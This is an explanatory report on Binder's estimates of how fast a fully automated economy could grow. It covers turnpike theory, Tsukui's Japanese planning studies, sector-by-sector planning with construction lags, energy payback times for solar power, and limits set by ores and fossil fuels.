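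**More labour.** Economists have measured how much factories switch between machinery and labour in response to small differences in wages. Binder applies their results to a wage fall of about 92%. Half of the industries in his model then use less than half as much machinery per unit of output. He warns against taking these numbers too seriously.

### Why older recipes give faster growth

Using historical tables can avoid that extrapolation, because the tables record how firms produced goods when labour was cheaper. Mechanisation has since raised output per worker, but it has also raised the capital needed per unit of output, and a machine economy's growth depends mainly on that capital requirement.

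In the one-industry economy, the modern recipe uses 50 cents of materials, 60 cents of machinery and 30 cents of labour per dollar of output. A hypothetical older recipe uses the same materials, but 40 cents of machinery and 60 cents of labour. At human wages the older recipe loses money, since materials and labour alone cost $1.10 per dollar of output. Robots and computing can replace the labour with 7 cents of extra capital in the older recipe and 3.5 cents in the modern one, bringing total capital to 47 cents and 63.5 cents respectively. If one-sixth of the capital wears out each year, the older recipe supports growth of 0.90 per year and the modern one 0.62.

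Binder combines American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year as an island with its own economy. The 2017 island makes all the robots and computers, and the islands can trade only goods that have changed little. A computer program then chooses the cheapest source for each of these goods. An old production method comes with everything it relied on, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 uses construction methods and even law firms from 1972. The program assigns much of heavy industry to the oldest years and most machinery to 1987.

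Binder considers the goods made by only 97 of the 398 industries comparable across years. For some, such as electricity and aluminium, he can compare kilowatt-hours or tonnes, and using older recipes for these alone gives the rate of 1.12 in the table. That result depends on recorded production methods and the removal of offices and services. The higher rates also require comparing goods whose quantities he can estimate only by adjusting sales for inflation, or whose quality has changed. For example, a machine tool from 1987 may not do everything that a 2017 model does.

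The historical capital figures have weaknesses too. For 1947, Binder has to use the mix of buildings and equipment from 1963. He also assumes that longer hours would raise output by as much in every year as in 2017. If the plants of 1947 already ran closer to their limits, this assumption exaggerates how fast an economy using their methods could grow. The figures also subtract depreciation, so if the plants were ageing in 1947, the figures would understate the capital needed to copy them.

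## The fastest route from today's economy

A doubling time of about a year applies only to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix. The American economy makes too little machinery and metal, and would have to change its proportions before it could grow that fast. Since the late 1940s, economists have studied the quickest way to make such a change, and they call their main results turnpike theorems.

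### Why a detour can be faster

A planner who wants as much as possible of some good at a distant date should first bring the economy to the fastest-growing mix, keep it there for most of the time, and switch to producing that good only near the end. The mix is like a turnpike, an American toll motorway. On a long journey, it is often faster to drive out of the way to reach the motorway, stay on it for most of the distance, and leave it near the destination.

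The two-good economy, which doubles every period when it has equal numbers of machines and units of energy, shows why. Suppose a planner wants as much energy as possible after five periods and has no use for machines by then. Each unit of energy at the end requires 0.3 machines and 0.1 units of energy one period earlier, a machine-to-energy ratio of 3. Each machine takes 0.2 machines and 0.4 units of energy to make, so producing those inputs requires 0.09 machines and 0.13 units of energy two periods before the end, a ratio of 0.69. The ratio is 1.16 three periods before the end and 0.94 four periods before, and it continues to approach 1 in earlier periods.

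If the economy starts with 100 of each good, the best plan looks like this:

| Periods left | Machines | Energy | Machines per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 98 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 193 | 205 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 421 | 362 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 665 | 961 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2,217 | 739 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 7,391 | – |

The plan leaves two of the first 100 units of energy unused. If the planner instead kept the two goods in balance to the end, the economy would finish with 3,200 units of energy and 3,200 unwanted machines. Balanced growth for four periods, followed by a sudden switch to energy in the last, would yield 5,333 units. The best plan yields more because it starts preparing for the switch a few periods ahead.

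The target affects only the last few periods. A planner who wanted machines and no energy would need ratios of 0.5, 1.33, 0.89 and 1.05 one, two, three and four periods before the end. In both cases, the imbalance shrinks to about 40% of its size and changes direction with each period further back. Going forward, an imbalance therefore grows to about two and a half times its size each period, as long as the economy uses everything it makes. An economy that began far out of balance would soon run short of one good, so a long plan has to leave its large imbalances to the end.

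### The theorems and their conditions

*Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) dates the idea to a memorandum Paul Samuelson wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1949. In their 1958 textbook, *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow fixed the proportions of the final stocks in advance and looked for the path that made those stocks as large as possible. Their theorem was that, if the plan is long enough, this path stays as close as one likes to the von Neumann ray for all but a small fraction of the time. Their proof covered only two sectors and paths already near the ray, and it was not quite complete.

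Radner (1961, reprinted 1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, proved a stronger result for any number of goods. A best path spends at most a fixed number of periods away from the ray, however long the plan is.

His proof uses the fact that, at the von Neumann prices, no plan can multiply the value of the economy's stock by more than the growth factor α in a period. Suppose the value is multiplied by at most 0.9α in any period when the mix is far from the ray. A plan of *T* periods that spends *n* of them far from the ray can then multiply the value by at most 0.9ⁿ × α*ᵀ*. But the planner can always throw away whatever the economy has too much of at the start and grow in balance from then on. If doing this multiplies the value by half of α*ᵀ*, the best plan must multiply it by at least that much. So 0.9ⁿ cannot be less than 0.5, and *n* is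 at most six, whether the plan runs for 20 periods or 200.

Radner considered two of his conditions the most restrictive. First, the planner's ranking of final stocks must not depend on their scale, so a planner who prefers two machines and one unit of energy to one machine and two units of energy must have the same preference when all the quantities are a thousand times larger. Second, the von Neumann ray must be the only direction of growth that breaks even, after interest, at the von Neumann prices.

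The two-good economy fails the condition on breaking even. Making only energy loses no value until the machines run out, so Radner's argument can't rule out doing that. Lionel McKenzie covered economies of this kind in 1963 and called the set of all activities that break even the von Neumann facet. A best path must come close to the facet, but it then settles on the fastest-growing mix only if every path that stays on the facet forever also settles on that mix.

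McKenzie (1976), in *Turnpike Theory*, extended the method to economies whose technology and preferences change over time and that may have no path of balanced growth. He also distinguished three kinds of turnpike, as Khan and Piazza explain. Samuelson's turnpike describes the middle of a long plan. In an early turnpike, plans with the same starting point but different goals begin in nearly the same way. In a late turnpike, plans with different starting points converge in the distant future. The early kind matters most for the first years after full automation, because a planner can begin without deciding what the economy should eventually produce.

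### When convergence is slow or fails

Suppose the only input needed to make a machine were half a unit of energy, and the only input needed to make a unit of energy were half a machine. Balanced growth would still double the economy each period. But a planner who wanted only energy at the end would need only machines one period earlier, only energy two periods earlier, and so on back to the start. The ratio of machines to energy would never approach 1.

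Convergence is slow when industries depend little on one another. If making each good took 0.45 units of itself and only 0.05 units of the other, balanced growth would again double the economy each period, but the imbalance would shrink by only 20% with each period counted back from the target. Reducing it to a tenth would take 11 periods, compared with three in the original example. Short plans may never get near the fastest-growing mix, since a planner with one period left should make the good that is wanted.

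The fastest-growing mix changes as technology changes. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) examines how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities vary over time. Under suitable conditions, the prices associated with efficient paths still converge on one another. If AI kept improving production, the mix an economy should aim for would therefore keep changing, though perhaps predictably.

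A planner who cares about consumption along the way, as well as the final stocks, has a different turnpike. Cass (1966), in *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation*, proved the turnpike theorem for such a planner over a finite period in an economy with a single good. The best path approaches the modified golden rule, the amount of capital per person at which the return on a little more capital equals the planner's impatience plus population growth. HET Website's *Optimal Growth* shows that the longer the plan, the more closely its path resembles that of a plan with no end date.

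Cass's planner therefore stops building up capital per person. Under full automation, where returns need not diminish, a planner who valued consumption would instead choose steady growth below the maximum rate, and the best mix of goods would include food, houses and clothing. With many goods and an impatient planner, the best path may not even converge. Most of the convergence theorems for this case require the planner to value the future nearly as much as the present, and economists have found examples in which a very impatient planner's best path cycles or behaves chaotically.

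### Tsukui's turnpike for Japan

The economist Jinkichi Tsukui applied the theory to input-output tables in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (1966). In his model, each industry has to build up capital and can choose among a limited number of recipes. He proved that the best path lies exactly on the von Neumann facet for most of the planning period. The planner's prices also stay near the von Neumann prices for most of that time.

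Two years later, Tsukui used Japan as his example in *Application of a turnpike theorem to planning for efficient accumulation* (1968). Murakami, Tokoyama and Tsukui followed up with *Efficient paths of accumulation and the turnpike of the Japanese economy* (1970), and Tsukui and Murakami published a book, *Turnpike optimality in input-output systems* (1979). Binder's calculation for the United States therefore has a precedent more than fifty years old.

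Tsukui's study is a precedent only for the method. Tsukui calculated what an efficient planner could do with Japan's industries, which is not evidence that an actual economy would take the same path. Japan also did not grow by following such a plan. *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*, a 2016 research note from the Japanese Cabinet Office, lists the methods behind the six national plans from 1955 to 1970. Officials projected overall growth or used econometric models, and the economy outgrew five of the six plans. The 1961–70 plan, for example, set a target of 7.2% a year, and actual growth was 10.7%.

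### Seeding a small automated sector

Part 2 of Binder's series begins with a simple model. Investors put a fixed share *i* of today's GDP into a fully automated sector every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at the von Neumann rate *g* on top of what investors add. After *t* years its capital is

*K* = (*iY*/*g*) × (*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

where *Y* is today's GDP. If the sector needs *v* dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, and the rest of the economy stands still, total output has doubled when *K*/*v* equals *Y*. This happens after

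*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*i*)

years. The table gives the result for a *v* of 3, roughly the figure for a whole rich country.

| Share of GDP invested | *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

Binder's own rounded figures are about five years if 13% of GDP is invested and about twelve if 0.1% is. He takes 13% as a rough upper limit, because private investment is about 18% of American GDP and only 13% of GDP goes into equipment, buildings and housing. The size of the seed matters far less than the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.6, investing a tenth as much delays the doubling by about four years, since the sector then has to grow about ten times as much by itself.

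The model uses the capital-output ratio of the whole American economy, including its houses and shops, and that ratio is too high for such fast growth. By the formula *g* = *s*/*v* − *d*, a sector with a ratio of 3 could grow by at most 0.33 a year, even if it reinvested everything and nothing wore out. A sector that grows by 0.6 a year and loses a tenth of its capital to wear each year needs a ratio of about 1.4. With that ratio, investing 13% of GDP in the sector would double total output in 3.4 years instead of 4.5.

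A more serious weakness is that the model treats all investment as interchangeable, as if the builders and suppliers who now put up houses and offices could deliver machine tools instead. This makes the answer too optimistic. Binder needs a model with separate industries to find out how long the switch would take.

### Binder's plan for 71 industries

Binder's main calculation starts from actual American output in 71 sectors. At every moment a planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use, from none to all of it, and how much new capacity to build. As in Part 1, output must cover inputs, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. Here it must also cover household consumption, which stays at today's level for every product. Net exports also stay fixed, and any additional production has to come from domestic plants.

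The planner aims to have as much capital as possible at the end of the plan, in the proportions of the fastest-growing mix. Because the goal and the limits involve only sums and fixed proportions, a computer can find the best plan by linear programming. Binder uses 71 sectors because the calculation would be too slow with 398.

Because the sectors grow at such different speeds, Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity. Every industry needs energy, and no other essential sector grows more slowly. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach two, four and eight times today's output, assuming no construction lags.

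| Scenario | 2× | 4× | 8× | Doubling time in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current plant hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| With robots and computing, current plant hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| With robots and computing, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The first doubling takes two to three times as long as the third. By the third, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix, and utilities double almost as fast as they ever will. As in Part 1, the cost of robots and computing makes little difference. Longer plant hours save almost two years on the first doubling. Power plants already run most of the week, so the saving must come largely from the factories and construction crews that build new power plants.

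Machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Machinery and metals start very small compared with what rapid growth requires, and the planner can give them new equipment first. Utilities start large, and the planner can divert little of the existing supply because households keep consuming as much as before. Most of the extra electricity has to come from new power plants, which need a lot of capital.

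An invented example shows how the two speeds are connected. Suppose an economy makes $1 of machinery and $10 of electricity a year. A machinery plant needs 50 cents of machinery for each dollar of yearly output, and a power plant needs $4. Ignore materials and wear. Doubling the electricity supply takes $40 of machinery, which the existing machinery plants would need 40 years to make. But if they first use all their output to build more machinery plants, their output doubles about every four months. The quickest plan is to do this for 2.2 years, until machinery output has grown eightyfold, and then build all the power plants in another six months. Electricity output doesn't grow for the first 2.2 years, but it doubles by 2.7 years.

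Binder's planner aims to reach the largest stock of capital in the right proportions, not to double electricity as soon as possible. A planner who cared only about electricity could presumably double it a little sooner, but with slower growth afterwards.

The robot population in the plan grows from almost nothing to about 20 million around the fourth year and, at emergency utilisation, to hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds the early growth broadly comparable with forecasts by the research group Epoch AI. Energy and raw materials limit growth more than robots do.

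### Construction lags, saving and scrap

These results assume that new plants start work at once. Binder next adds the same delay in every sector between using the materials and having the capital, and limits the share of GDP that the economy may invest. All the following figures are for emergency utilisation. Each cell gives the years until utilities double, with the years until they quadruple in brackets.

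| Maximum saving rate | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 (3.8) | 4.1 (6.0) | 5.6 (7.8) |
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (over 10) |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by about 1.7 years. The delay is longer than the lag because the economy has to build several generations of plants in sequence, and the lag applies to each one. Binder thinks an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for round-the-clock construction by robots. Most factories today take one to two years to build, so the one-year column may be a better guide to the early years, when automated construction is still new.

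The lag calculation is slightly too pessimistic in one way, because the model starts with nothing under construction and so no new capital appears until the first lag has passed. A real economy always has some plants nearing completion.

Saving more than about 70% of GDP brings no further gain, because the machinery and construction sectors cannot expand any faster. If the economy invests only 20% of GDP, utilities still double in less than six years, assuming no lags. Both rates include the replacement of worn-out capital. Private investment in the United States today is slightly lower, at 18% of GDP, and much of it goes into things that a machine economy would not need.

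The saving rate need not be high from the start. If consumption stays at today's level, the share invested passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, because the rest of the economy grows. Binder doubts that people would accept this for long. In one alternative, consumption starts to grow after a year, and utilities double in about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. Consumption can't grow sooner because several sectors currently deliver their whole surplus to households and need time to expand first. In Binder's results, people who save 60–80% consume more within a few years than people on the low-saving paths.

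Converting or dismantling existing capital would save little time. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but much of it is in housing, shops and hospitals. Binder lets the planner demolish any sector's capital and recover part of it as building work, machinery and electronics. Even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery, utilities double at most a few months sooner. Most of the capital is producing things that people still want, and a spare house is of little use for building a factory. Delaying purchases of new cars and appliances hardly helps either, since durable goods are less than 2% of consumption.

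In his August 2026 essay, Binder says that electricity would double in about four years and again in another two. This matches both his case with emergency utilisation and a half-year lag and his case with current plant hours and no lag. He gives no figures for current hours with a lag, which would be slower than both. The four-year estimate thus already relies on plants that run around the clock.

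The starting point creates errors in both directions. The plan assumes that full automation already works everywhere and that investors are ready to spend, so it leaves out the time needed to reach that point. But it also uses tables from 2017, which describe an economy that had not yet adjusted to AI. By the time full automation arrived, firms would probably have shifted some way towards making machinery, chips and power plants, which would shorten the transition.

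### Markets instead of a planner

No planner runs the American economy, although military planners did use Leontief's tables to study how quickly industry could be remobilised for a war with the Soviet Union. Prices would have to allocate resources instead. Binder expects investors to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Physical goods would at first become more expensive, and the higher prices would bring idle factories back into use. More people might work in factories during the boom, even though robots would soon replace them.

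This response is right as far as it goes, since the planner would want more machinery too. Economists have also proved turnpike theorems for competitive markets, but the households in a typical theorem live forever, can trade at known prices for every future date, and care about the future almost as much as the present. Real investors would have to guess how many power plants other firms were about to order, and what a lathe would be worth once machinery output had grown tenfold.

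In the two-good economy, a wrong guess about demand delays growth but does not lower the growth rate afterwards. Balanced growth turns 100 of each good into 400 of each in two periods. Suppose producers overestimate the demand for machines and make 220 in the first period instead of 200. The extra 20 machines use so much energy that the economy can make only 120 units of energy, and many machines sit idle in the next period for lack of it. If idle machines can be stored, the economy can recover its balance with 320 of each good after two periods, a delay of about a third of a period. If they can't, it has only 240 of each. Repeated mistakes would add up, but real firms can often save energy by using a different recipe, which the example doesn't allow.

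Caution could slow growth as much as error. If power companies waited to see the new factories before ordering turbines, and machine-tool makers waited for firm orders before expanding, these delays would act like a longer construction lag. In Binder's results, increasing the lag from six months to a year makes the first doubling take about a year and a half longer.

A market might also be faster than the planner, because it doesn't guarantee that consumption stays at today's level. If investors outbid households for steel, electricity and builders, more of these would go into growth, and people without shares in the new industries could become poorer for some years. Governments might then tax or restrict the boom, which would slow it.

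Japan had a small version of such a boom in 1956. According to *Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period*, private investment drove national income up by 13.9% in a year, when the government had planned for about 5%. Machinery makers fell behind on their orders, credit ran short and inflation rose. Japanese firms turned to foreign suppliers, and imports grew at a rate of about 80% a year until the country had lost half its foreign currency reserves. The government tightened its policies, and the boom ended. The interruption was brief, and Japan grew by about 10% a year through the 1960s. But Japan could buy machinery from abroad when its own factories could not deliver in time. If every large economy tried to automate at once, they would all bid for the same machine tools.

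## Energy and raw materials as limits on speed

The growth rates in the previous sections are for an economy that burns fossil fuels and mines ore of today's quality. It could not keep doing either for many doublings. Poorer ores would raise the cost of metals without slowing growth much. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries, even at the costs expected for 2030, would cut the growth rate by more than two-fifths.

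### Energy payback time

The energy payback time is how long an energy system needs to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on these panels can't grow by more than a tenth per day, even if everything else is free, because each new panel costs ten days of an existing panel's output. In general,

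*g* ≤ 1/*T*

where *T* is the payback time. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 × *T*, or 6.9 days for these panels. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to make further panels before they have repaid their own energy.

Real economies also need energy for steel mills, robots and homes. If these use half of it, the maximum growth rate halves. With an energy payback time of one year, growth is then limited to 0.5 per year, and doubling takes at least 1.4 years.

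Present solar systems take about one year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, according to Philipps and Warmuth's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE. This time depends heavily on sunshine. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports that the same type of Chinese-made panel would take 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada. These times limit growth to 2.3 and 0.70 per year, respectively.

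Estimates of energy payback time also depend on what is counted. The University of Michigan's *Solar PV Energy* (2026) puts the energy that silicon panels deliver at 7.2 to 11.4 times the energy used to make them, which gives a payback time of 2.2 to 3.5 years for panels that last 25 years. Many studies get shorter times by crediting a panel with the energy in the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which is more than the energy in the electricity itself. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) adds that storage, backup plants and grid connections can greatly change the energy balance of a whole power system, even when the balance for the panels alone is good.

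The world added 605 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, bringing the total to 2.8 terawatts (TW). Capacity grew at a rate of about 0.24 per year. If a panel takes one year to generate the energy used to make it, making the new panels took roughly a quarter as much energy as all the world's panels delivered that year.

### Why electricity would be the slowest sector

In Part 4 of his series, Binder calculates payback times for other products. A sector's payback time is how long it takes to make enough of its product to build a copy of itself, including what its suppliers use. A steel mill, for example, has to make as much steel as went into its furnaces and the machines that made them. Binder assumes full automation, emergency utilisation and no offices or services for human workers.

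| Sector | Payback time today | Payback time with solar electricity replacing fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.57 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Electricity's payback time in the solar economy is about 20 times that of machine tools and 30 times that of steel. This limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy can grow at only 0.48 per year, doubling every 1.4 years. With fossil fuels, it could grow at 1.15 per year and double in about seven months. Today's figure for electric power is so low partly because much of the energy for building power plants comes as fuel, which the table lists under oil and gas.

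Even if energy cost nothing, the fossil-fuel economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. The machinery and steel industries would then limit growth.

### The cost of leaving fossil fuels

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests the same change with less favourable assumptions, including today's offices and services. Binder replaces the whole power supply with a single technology, using official US cost projections, and works out which industries would have to supply the equipment. The table gives annual growth at emergency utilisation, before accounting for construction lags.

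| Power supply | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The fossil-fuel economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.79 per year, doubling every 10.5 months. At 2030 costs, the doubling time rises to 18.5 months with solar and batteries and to 16.6 months with nuclear power. Solar without storage appears to allow much faster growth than solar with batteries, but factories that stopped at sunset would lose most of the benefit of running around the clock. Four-hour batteries wouldn't last the night, and the calculation leaves out extra transmission lines and backup power.

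Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. This is reasonable for vehicles, since electric motors waste far less energy than engines do. Switching a furnace to electricity saves much less energy, so heavy industry might need more electricity than he assumes.

### A power system built to last one year

Part 4 also includes a design for a solar power system that can multiply quickly. Today's panels last about 25 years, and most of their mass is for durability. Shorter-lived equipment suits a fast-growing economy better, so Binder designs every component to last one year and makes it as light as he can.

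The panel is a plastic film, much like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and machines unroll it and staple it to the ground. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one infrared. A square metre of film weighs 100 grams, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel. It takes 4.08 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts over day and night at a sunny site. At that rate, the film alone generates as much energy as was used to make it in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

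The film also needs wiring and storage. Copper cables take the current to a converter, which raises the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it to the factories. For storage, iron-air batteries charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but their main ingredient, iron ore, takes almost no energy to produce.

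With 1,000 km of transmission, the complete system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. The wiring accounts for 6.6 of those days, storage for 2.0 and the panels for 1.8. The total falls to 4.3 days if the system is next to the factories and rises to 28.4 days if it is 3,000 km away.

These figures are based on the energy that industry now uses to make each material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and that ratio has barely improved in decades. The design saves energy mainly by using less material.

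The payback time so far leaves out the energy needed to build the factories that make the system. In Binder's example, an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build and uses 62 million MJ a year to make 810 tonnes of aluminium. After 16 days, it has used as much energy making aluminium as it took to build. A slow economy spreads the energy used to build the cell over a lot of metal, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average cell is less than three weeks old, so the energy used to build it matters almost as much as the energy used to make the aluminium.

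For the 1,000 km system with storage, adding up all the factories in this way gives

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

where *g* is growth per day. The first term is the energy that goes into new panels, wiring and batteries, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Binder then adds delays, including refining times, the wait for sunrise and two to five weeks to build each factory. All times in the table are in days.

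| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, with factories | Shortest doubling time, with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to factories, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Next to factories, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

At 1,000 km, storage shortens the payback time because a line without it has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much metal. Transport between factories would add delay, but Binder finds that the doubling time stays at about a month or less even with 12 days of transport for every link in the supply chain. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the 1,000 km system with storage would double in 32 days, not counting delays.

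Nobody makes the complete system, and two of its key parts are far from ready. Philipps and Warmuth list perovskite cells among laboratory results, while crystalline silicon dominates the market. Chemists have shown that the battery's catalyst works for hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. Binder also relied on Claude to size the factories and estimate how long they would take to build. He warns against taking the precise figures too seriously but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust, because the energy needed is spread over many materials.

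The result limits only how fast the energy supply could grow. Robots, vehicles and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder finds it harder to work out the limits on their growth from basic physics. With today's methods of making machinery, the growth rate would be at most about 1.5 per year even if energy were free, a doubling time of five and a half months.

### Poorer ores

An ore's grade is the share of metal in the rock. Copper miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today, so they now process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Halving the grade doubles the rock processed per tonne of metal and roughly doubles the energy used in mining and milling. The energy used in smelting stays the same, because the mill delivers the same concentrate whatever the ore's grade. Fizaine and Court (2015) compared 34 metals and found that energy use over the whole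 supply chain rises by only about 50% when the grade halves.

The energy needed to extract scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc may eventually jump. In 1976, the geologist Brian Skinner argued that these metals occur either in distinct ore minerals or as scattered atoms inside ordinary rock, with little in between. Mills can separate grains of ore mineral from the rest of the rock, but extracting scattered atoms would mean breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, this "mineralogical barrier" probably lies at a grade of around 0.1%. Iron and aluminium are so common that they have no such barrier.

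*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes estimates of how much more capital mines would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew, with no improvement in technology:

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Duplicating the world's capital would therefore take another 800 million tonnes and require mining ore with as little as about 0.37% copper. An economy five times today's size would need 3,200 million tonnes beyond what has already been mined, and would have to use ore with 0.25% copper. An economy ten times today's size would need 7,200 million, but geologists estimate that only 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes remain,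 including undiscovered deposits.

Copper could limit the speed of growth well before it ran out. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and copying all existing capital in one year would take 35 times that much. A machine economy would not need to copy every house and shop, but it would still have to expand mining greatly before it could grow that fast.

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. By Binder's figures, making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ and a kilogram of copper 37 MJ, so the two wires take about the same energy to make. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which is acceptable in a factory but less so in a robot's arm.

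Dysprosium, which helps the strong magnets in electric motors withstand heat, is harder to replace. Mining it also brings up far larger amounts of other rare-earth metals. An economy could discard the surplus metals, or use ordinary ferrite magnets, which store about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

**Iron.** Steel is the main metal in the fastest-growing mix, and iron ore reserves would last 76 years at the present rate of production. The best ore is only about twice as rich as the worst, so using poorer deposits would not raise costs much. But if production doubled every year, the reserves would last less than six years. Known resources are more than four times as large, but using all of them would add only about two years.

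Binder tests how much these costs matter by multiplying the capital that mines need while leaving other industries unchanged. Each cell gives growth per year. At today's mining costs, growth is 0.79 per year.

| Mining that needs more capital | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
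| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining, oil and gas | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

If all extraction needed 20 times as much capital, the economy would take 4.2 years to double, but most of that slowdown would come from oil and gas. At realistic costs, poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 per year. These estimates are somewhat too optimistic because they include the extra capital but not the extra energy needed to grind poorer ore. In Chile, copper ore grades fell by 25% between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%.

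### Oil, gas and coal

Fossil fuels, unlike metals, can't be reused because people burn them. Oil companies have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building the capital that exists today. Building that much capital again would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil burned for other purposes in the meantime. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than remains. If the economy doubled every year, growth that depended on oil would end in little more than two years.

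Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last much longer. Binder expects climate damage to set the limit for these fuels before supplies run out. But a country that ignored the damage could grow faster than one that relied on solar power and batteries. After three years, its economy would be 10.7 times as large at a growth rate of 0.79 per year, compared with 3.9 times for the solar-powered country at 0.45.

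### Heat and ecological limits

In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath rejects the idea of explosive growth. He argues that computers must give off heat when they erase information, and that real machines always give off more than the theoretical minimum. More efficient computers would not help, because people would use them more. He also argues that faster growth would mean using more materials and discarding products sooner, on a planet whose ecosystems are already under strain.

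The argument that computing's energy use would limit speed is weak. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the futurist Anders Sandberg points out that today's computers use far more energy than the theoretical minimum, so they could become much more efficient. Even present chips may use too little energy to be a limit. In Binder's model, a server that replaces 130 workers draws 12 kilowatts, or 92 watts per worker, about as much as a human body. That figure depends on Binder's uncertain estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain.

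The argument about materials is stronger, though Herrmann-Pillath gives no numbers. To supply the 18 TW the world now uses, Binder's one-year power system would contain 67 million tonnes of carbon, mostly in plastic. At 1,000 TW it would contain 3.7 billion tonnes, and the economy would have to recycle or replace all of it every year.

Solar power also causes some emissions, mainly from manufacturing. The University of Michigan gives a range of 14 to 72 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1,001 for coal. At those rates, 100 TW of solar electricity would release 12 to 63 billion tonnes a year. The upper figure exceeds today's emissions from all sources. Factories would emit much less if they ran on solar power, but an economy that doubled every year would have little time to convert them.

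### Limits on final size

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy rather than raw materials to limit how large a machine economy could become. They note that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mines. But at 3% growth, people had 23 years to adjust each time the economy doubled, while in a machine economy they might have only one year.

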